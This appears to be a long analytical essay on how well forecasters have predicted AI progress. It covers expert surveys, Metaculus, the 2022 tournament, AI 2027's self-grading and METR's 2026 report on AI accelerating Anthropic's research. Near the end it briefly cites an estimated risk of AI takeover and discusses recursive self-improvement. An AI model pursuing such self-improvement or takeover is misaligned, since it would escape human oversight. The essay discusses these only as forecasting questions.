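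Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than predict a date. In both 2016 and 2022, they put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away. Over those six years, the typical median date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. If Alexander is right, the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck, because researchers gave their usual answer at a time when it happened to be true.

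### Metaculus

Metaculus scores its forecasters publicly, which gives them an incentive to be accurate. Metaculus reviewed its own record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 users had made about 10,500 forecasts. The community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182.

A critic had used a smaller set of questions, found a score of 0.237 and called the community's performance close to chance. Metaculus replied that some questions are hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the community's probabilities on these 64 questions would still score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This defence is fair, but it also means 64 questions are too few to show whether the community was well calibrated.

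Metaculus also scored 88 questions whose answers were numbers or dates, using the continuous ranked probability score. This in effect splits each question into many yes-or-no questions ("Will it be below 10? Below 20?") and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, much better than the 0.172 a forecaster would get by treating every possible answer as equally likely. The AI questions covered laws, funding and the popularity of research topics as well as what AI could do, so a good score on them doesn't fully show that the community forecast AI progress well.

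None of these scores shows whether the forecasters were too fast or too slow. An earlier outside check of 41 Metaculus questions, each asking whether some AI development would happen by a given date, found that the community expected about 17 to come true and 11 did. Well-calibrated forecasts would have had only about a 2.5% chance of a result that low if the questions were independent, but they weren't, because one slow year for AI could affect many of them. Most also looked only a few months ahead. The result is still some evidence that these forecasters expected too much.

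A much larger study found a similar bias. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets. Events given a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time. But the platforms gave technology events too high a chance, according to the Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study* (Blizovsky, 2026). Technology includes much besides AI, and many such questions ask whether a company will do something by a deadline, which companies often fail to do.

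### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor used to show how widely experts differ, also included questions about the near future. It involved 89 superforecasters, 80 experts and 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants worked in teams for cash prizes (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*). The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

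By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, including four about AI's abilities. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

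| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by much more. Their forecasts on the olympiad question have Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible.

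Four questions are a small sample, and errors on them are correlated, because anyone who failed to foresee how fast language models would improve after 2022 would have missed on all four. The table is good evidence that both groups misjudged that trend, but a poor basis for concluding that they misjudge AI in general.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. On the institute's standardised scale, the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy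 by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

Experts overestimated progress on two questions about climate technology, which complicates the claim that experts underrate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may come more from enthusiasm for their field than from knowledge of it.

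### Why early surprises come in first

Forecasts of when something will happen are unusually hard to score fairly, because early arrivals can be counted before late ones. If each of a hundred milestones had a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, a perfect forecaster would put each one's median arrival about 14 years away. After one year, around five milestones would have arrived, all about 13 years before their medians, and none could yet be late. Scoring only those five would wrongly suggest that the forecaster had expected progress to be much too slow.

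*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrated this bias by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 had a scheduled resolution date later than August 2024, when Lehmann collected the data, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. Leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if its answer is already known, avoids the bias.

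A milder form of the problem affects forecasts of a record, such as the best test score by the end of 2026. The best score so far can only rise or stay the same, so a forecast that was too low can be proven wrong in April, but one that was too high can't be proven wrong until the end of December. If someone grades such forecasts in October, the ones already proven wrong will mostly be those that were too low.

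### Forecasts made since 2025

The most recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), has this weakness. In October 2026, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Some of the misses are too large for this weakness to explain.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
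| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd), lower for most panellists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd), lower on average for the panel | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by early May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
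| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult competitive programming problems. Both forecasts date from around August 2025, and AI passed both before the end of that year. By September 2026, AI's FrontierMath score had almost reached the 97% that Todd had expected for 2030.

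METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute told panellists that the horizon was 1.5 hours and asked what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, AI had made nearly all of the progress expected by December. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October considered that on track.

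Todd's own forecast is that the annualised revenue of leading AI companies (their recent rate of sales scaled up to a full year) will reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. This is the only forecast he thinks may prove too high.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the new one and the older, slower one. He also misread low benchmark scores. When scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI may soon solve a test on which it now scores only a few percent. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

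Only the forecast about work tasks had reached its deadline when Todd wrote, so it is the only one in the table that passes Lehmann's filter. The outcomes of the other four also share a cause, since better models raise both test scores and sales. But timing can't explain a score of 94% against forecasts below 32%, because no result in November or December could have made those forecasts correct.

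A different group of forecasters did better on some of the same material. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the actual results. RE-Bench tests machine learning research, and a score of 1 matches the level of human experts. SWE-Bench Verified tests repairing real software, Cybench tests cybersecurity, and OSWorld tests simple office tasks on a computer.

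| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Of the five forecasts, two were almost exact, two underestimated progress and one overestimated it. All five were for the same fixed date, so early surprises can't have distorted the result. These forecasters gave nearly the right figure for FrontierMath a year ahead. Most LEAP panellists answered months later and gave a lower figure, even though they were forecasting for a date a year further off.

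The 421 respondents were an unusual group who probably followed these tests more closely than the average professor does. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and most of those who worked in AI had five years' experience or less. Later respondents also had some luck, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% shortly after the survey opened, and they could take that into account.

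The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear danger from medium to high, and it did. Many had reasoned correctly that models wouldn't invent new kinds of weapon, but they overlooked that a model could also be rated high for giving useful help to people with only basic training.

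### Mathematics

Mathematics surprised forecasters more than any other ability. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, over a thousand researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

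The researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years later than that announcement, but a median alone doesn't show how wrong they were. Someone with a very wide distribution could have that median and still give 2026 a real chance. Todd gave a 7% probability by December 2027, which would result in a Brier score of 0.86. He had thought AI might master hard problems with known answers long before it had new ideas, but that gap turned out to be small.

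LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, since it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted a solution. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question to 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A solution in 2026 doesn't contradict that forecast, but few people who read it would have prepared for one within about a year.

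Some forecasters were much closer. In July 2025, traders in the play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance that this would happen between 2025 and 2029. That November, forecasters on a Metaculus question (isinlor, 2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Also in July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". People who seek out such questions are likely to be more interested in them than the average survey respondent, which may have helped here, as it may have helped the AI Digest's forecasters. But with so many forecasts, a few were bound to look good afterwards.

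The same results make the 2016 survey look less accurate. Its respondents gave even odds that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, while the 2022 group put the date at 2037. Progress was fast after AI reached olympiad gold. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Fortune, 2026), and in July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved the Jacobian conjecture. The 2016 median was about 40 years late. Levermore's score could not include this error, because a 2066 forecast still looked reasonable in early 2023. The survey's accuracy on the tasks forecast to come first was a poor guide to its accuracy on the harder ones.

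### Forecasts that were too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario made numerical predictions for 2025, which its forecasters have since graded themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario's. They estimated in February 2026 that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, or 13 to 17 months for each year of the scenario, and Todd cited that range in October.

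The single figure hides large differences between predictions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that a leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI did in October. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 revenue was well above the prediction, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest AI company.

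The forecasters' published trajectory for METR's time horizon contained an error. The time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that trajectory, but at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one. Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall mean, about 65% in February, gave equal weight to categories such as revenue and computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised it to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, but they published every prediction and result, so readers can check the grades.

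AI progress has moved at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, but *AI 2027* was still closer than most forecasts from 2025. Its pace reflected the year its forecasters considered most likely for AGI, which was earlier than their median estimates.

Company leaders rarely say whether the dates they give are the most likely ones, their median estimates or their hopes. Dario Amodei said at Davos in 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes both. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent claims about AI, marks Musk's forecast as a miss, along with Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce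 that year.

By September 2026 the site had settled five of the 11 claims it tracks, and only one had come true. That claim was that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and the site credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had bet on it against another researcher, Paul Christiano. Betting on an outcome is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen, because a bet shows only that someone thinks the odds are worth taking.

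The site's record of one correct prediction in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because five is a tiny sample and the site collects what it calls the loudest predictions. It also grades each claim as a hit or a miss, so a delay of six months counts the same as a delay of thirty years. Todd rates company leaders' forecasts much more favorably. He thinks anyone who heard a leader promise something in six months, and expected it in six to 18, would have done pretty well. The two accounts are compatible, because a leader can miss nearly every deadline and still be closer to the right date than an expert who said 2054.

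In January 2026 Amodei made another prediction, which is now close to its deadline: AI would replace most of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. By then Anthropic had disclosed that AI was writing most of the company's code. The earlier claim about code may therefore have been premature rather than foolish, although one AI company's programmers are hardly typical.

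### Abilities and effects on the economy

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still can't find enough of them.

AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton wrong because it grades him on employment, but he made two predictions. He predicted that software would read scans better than doctors, which employment figures can't confirm or refute. He also predicted that hospitals would then need fewer doctors, or at least no new ones, and this was clearly wrong. His advice to medical schools would therefore have been bad even if he had been completely right about the software.

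Hinton's mistake suggests that experts might underrate what AI can do and overrate its effect on the economy. There is fairly good evidence that forecasts made since 2022 have underrated AI's abilities, although the AI Digest's respondents were nearly right. Most forecasters didn't overrate the economic effect. They correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, as Todd himself did. They deserve only modest credit, because it is easy to predict that a huge economy will look much the same in 18 months. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did as well as the individual participants.

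Forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey were more confident of rapid progress than almost anyone, yet they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical forecast only to about $19 billion. The share of work tasks done with AI's help also exceeded the forecast.

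The same respondents overestimated how strongly the public would react. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people.

The errors therefore seem to depend more on who has to change for a measure to move than on whether the measure is technical or economic. An AI company can raise a test score by training a better model, and it can sell that model within days. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly measures like these would change. A fall in the number of radiologists requires hospitals, insurers, regulators and patients to change what they do, and the people who predicted quick changes of this kind have mostly expected them too soon. This second group is small and consists mainly of famous people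 whose predictions others remembered because they were bold. Nobody has scored a large, representative set of forecasts about jobs.

AI's effects are also small relative to the US economy. According to Zero Shot Press, US employers cited AI as a reason for about 55,000 layoffs in 2025, in a workforce of more than 160 million. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is very large for two companies, but it equals about a third of one percent of US GDP. AI companies could beat every sales forecast for another year or two before the effect became easy to see in the national accounts.

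## What the record can show about forecasts of AGI itself

A forecaster who predicted test scores or company revenue well may still be badly wrong about AGI, and nobody can check this directly, because AGI can arrive only once. Even when it does, people will learn little about whose probabilities were better.

Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Consider an observer who trusts both men equally and treats Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If the explosion happens before 2029, the observer should be 71% confident that Kokotajlo had the better estimate (0.5 ÷ 0.7). If it doesn't, the observer should be 62% confident that Erdil did (0.8 ÷ 1.3). Either outcome would leave considerable doubt about which of them is the better forecaster.

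People may not even agree on whether AGI has arrived, since some already count today's systems as AGI, while the LEAP panel might not count any system as AGI for another twenty years.

The predictions that have failed so far are also a one-sided sample. A prediction of AGI by 2000 has already failed, but a prediction of 2060 can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Until then, every failed prediction will be one that expected AGI too soon, even if most forecasters turn out to have expected it far too late.

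### Sixty years of predictions

Some famous forecasts of AGI were badly wrong. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who knew as much about the field as anyone alive, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong by at least four decades. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

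But people remember these predictions because they failed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a broader collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature from 1950 onward. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third placed AGI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, the most common range. Fifteen predictions had already failed. Most of these were from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and they clustered around the same range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that AI experts expect AGI just in time to save them from dying. The predictions didn't fit that pattern, since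 only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" recorded how each person had arrived at a date. The "experts" therefore included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, while several AI researchers counted as amateurs. Ray Kurzweil was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions.

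| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more, or perhaps because people who think it is far off tend to choose other careers.

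The habit of answering "about twenty years" remained after the correction, and it can be reasonable. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, its median date would always be twenty years away, and an honest forecaster would give that answer every year until it arrived. But if twenty years had been the right median all along, the chance of sixty years passing without AGI would have been only one in eight. The record is therefore moderate evidence against those forecasters. It is more worrying that decades of research seem to have changed the answer so little.

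Armstrong and Sotala's better argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right, but people forecasting AGI get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress through "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers for such a prediction, their median answer was decades too late.

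Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped to make a significant advance in a single summer. Case studies like these can show why a particular argument failed, but not how often similar arguments fail, because researchers don't choose the cases at random.

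### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament that had come due and their long-run forecasts of the risk to humanity. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others. If their views had been distinctive, those views would have deserved extra weight.

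Forecasting records on shorter questions don't support superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk or predictions that AGI will arrive soon. The superforecasters' estimates were much lower than those of AI experts, and some readers had trusted them more because of those records.

The tournament could easily have missed a real link, though. Suppose the true correlation between short-range skill and long-run views is 0.3, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Suppose also that skill explains only a fifth of the variation in people's scores, and luck the rest. The measured correlation would then be about 0.13. Among the 169 superforecasters and experts, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in twelve, which is too often for statisticians to normally count it as evidence. Also, only four of the 38 questions were about AI's abilities, and the long-run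 forecasts were about catastrophe rather than the date of AGI.

Short-range and long-range forecasting may also require different skills. Assuming that little will change works well over two years, but could lead to very large errors over twenty years in a fast-moving field. A good record on one technology may not carry over to another. Ramez Naam, who predicted the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did, made a sceptic's case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). His earlier predictions suggest he thinks well about technological trends, but solar panels don't help design better solar panels, so his record is weak evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development.

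### How a rational forecast should move

Forecasts can be tested before the event by looking at how they change. A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

Say an adviser gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, and a major report is due next month. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the report will raise her forecast to 60%, and a three in four chance that it will lower it to 20%:

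0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

Her forecast is consistent. If she thought the report was equally likely to move her to 60% or 20%, the average would be 40%, and she should say 40% now. She can expect to change her mind, but if she already knows which way her forecast will move on average, she hasn't used everything she knows.

Long runs of revisions in one direction are therefore suspicious. If upward and downward revisions are equally large and equally likely, the chance that eight in a row go in the same direction is 1 in 128.

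Real steps are often unequal, however. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years if it hasn't arrived already. A perfect forecaster starts with a 41% chance that it arrives within that period and, if nothing happens, lowers this each year to 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and then 0%. This unbroken run of cuts has a 59% chance of happening, but the large jump to 100% if AGI does arrive balances the cuts on average. Conversely, someone who thinks AI progress may stall in any given year should bring their date forward a little each year it doesn't.

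*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the principle into a test by comparing the movement in a person's probability with the drop in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement must equal the drop in uncertainty on average. Since uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, total movement by then should average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability.

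They illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Someone who keeps swinging between 20% and 80% without getting more certain will soon move much more than that.

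Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and people who made large revisions on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting exchange passed the test once the researchers removed very brief fluctuations. Individual forecasters seem to overreact somewhat, but a big market may correct for it.

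Most AGI forecasts are in the wrong form for this test. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a series of expected values, such as expected dates, can't be shown to be irrational unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain each one was. The test is also better at detecting back-and-forth swings than steady drift in one direction, and steady drift is what AGI forecasters are mainly accused of.

### Three sets of revisions

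AI Impacts' 50% date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. A team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed researchers in late 2019, including some who had answered in 2016. Respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and the newly contacted researchers held views similar to those in the 2016 survey, so researchers' expectations do seem to have been stable before the 2023 survey.

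The jump in forecasts in 2023 is easy to defend, because ChatGPT had come out since the 2022 survey and a big surprise should cause a big revision. It is harder to justify how little the forecasts moved in the preceding six years. By 2022 AI could already do several things that the typical researcher had expected to take years, so researchers were probably underreacting before ChatGPT made the progress obvious. But one jump is too little evidence to establish a pattern, and the people who answered in 2023 weren't all the same people who had answered in 2022.

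On Metaculus, the community's median forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five in roughly four years. A median can move much more sharply than the beliefs behind it. For example, a forecaster might be torn between two theories. If current methods are enough, she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years. If AGI needs a new idea, she thinks it will arrive 30 to 90 years from now, with every year equally likely. When she gives current methods a 30% chance of being enough, her median is 47 years away. Doubling that chance to 60% brings her median to eight years away.

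Erdil's dates also moved earlier over several years. Benjamin Todd's habit of splitting the difference between the old pace and the new would produce the same pattern of repeated corrections in one direction. So there is decent evidence that many forecasters revised too slowly. It is weaker than the number of examples suggests, because the forecasters were all watching the same AI models improve, and a run of progress that was unusually fast or slow by chance would have moved all their forecasts in the same direction.

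During 2025, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project pushed back his median date for AI that matches top experts. He brought it forward in April 2026 and again in November 2026. A critic might suspect that he was just reacting to the latest news.

A rough version of Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't support the charge. It needs probabilities for a fixed deadline, so consider the chance that this AI arrives before 2029. Kokotajlo's figures imply about 50% in April 2025 and 28% in early 2026. Reasonable guesses for April and November 2026 are 45% and 70%. The movement is:

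0.22² + 0.17² + 0.25² ≈ 0.14

Kokotajlo's uncertainty fell only from 0.25 to 0.21, less than a third as much as his forecast moved. A single forecast can do this by chance, even if the forecaster is rational. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin proved that total movement above 2.07 is enough to reject rationality with 95% confidence. Reaching that would take more than eight swings of 50 percentage points each. They suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Even if the AI doesn't arrive in time, Kokotajlo's total will be only about 0.63, well below both figures.

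### METR's report from inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, a single report led several forecasters to move their AGI dates at once. From August to October, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR published its findings on 5 November. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

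The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of a model's ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Version of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
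| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

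Few forecasters had expected this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had dismissed as too fast.

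Lifland and colleagues also point out that a 1.7-times speed-up in overall progress is a bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labor, so more productive employees alone would speed it up by less than 1.7 times.

Five days after METR's report, the group published new forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They used several methods:

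- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI could do gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a match with a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date.

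The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on Anthropic's data and all assume that a recent trend will continue or strengthen. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these probably wouldn't change the main conclusions.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) also reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. Christiano has not always bet on fast progress, having taken the slower side of the olympiad bet against Yudkowsky. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence,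 again assuming no slowdown.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By mid-November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027. He changed his mind partly because of METR's report, but also because he had spent three months debating the question and watching AI advance in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers. He had come to think that AI might make similar progress in AI research.

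### What outsiders couldn't see

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and said it removed this evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about it.

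Outsiders therefore have to decide how much to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic for the work, apart from free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny also notes that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosing this is better than not doing so, but a company that can choose which evidence the public sees still has a lot of influence over what people conclude.

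Anthropic may also have wanted its progress to look fast. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) warned readers that the company was about to sell shares to the public, but still concluded that a crude form of self-improvement was under way. The company's earlier public statements suggest otherwise. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup at just under two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. If Anthropic had been exaggerating for investors, it would probably have rounded its estimate up to two and claimed a doubling.

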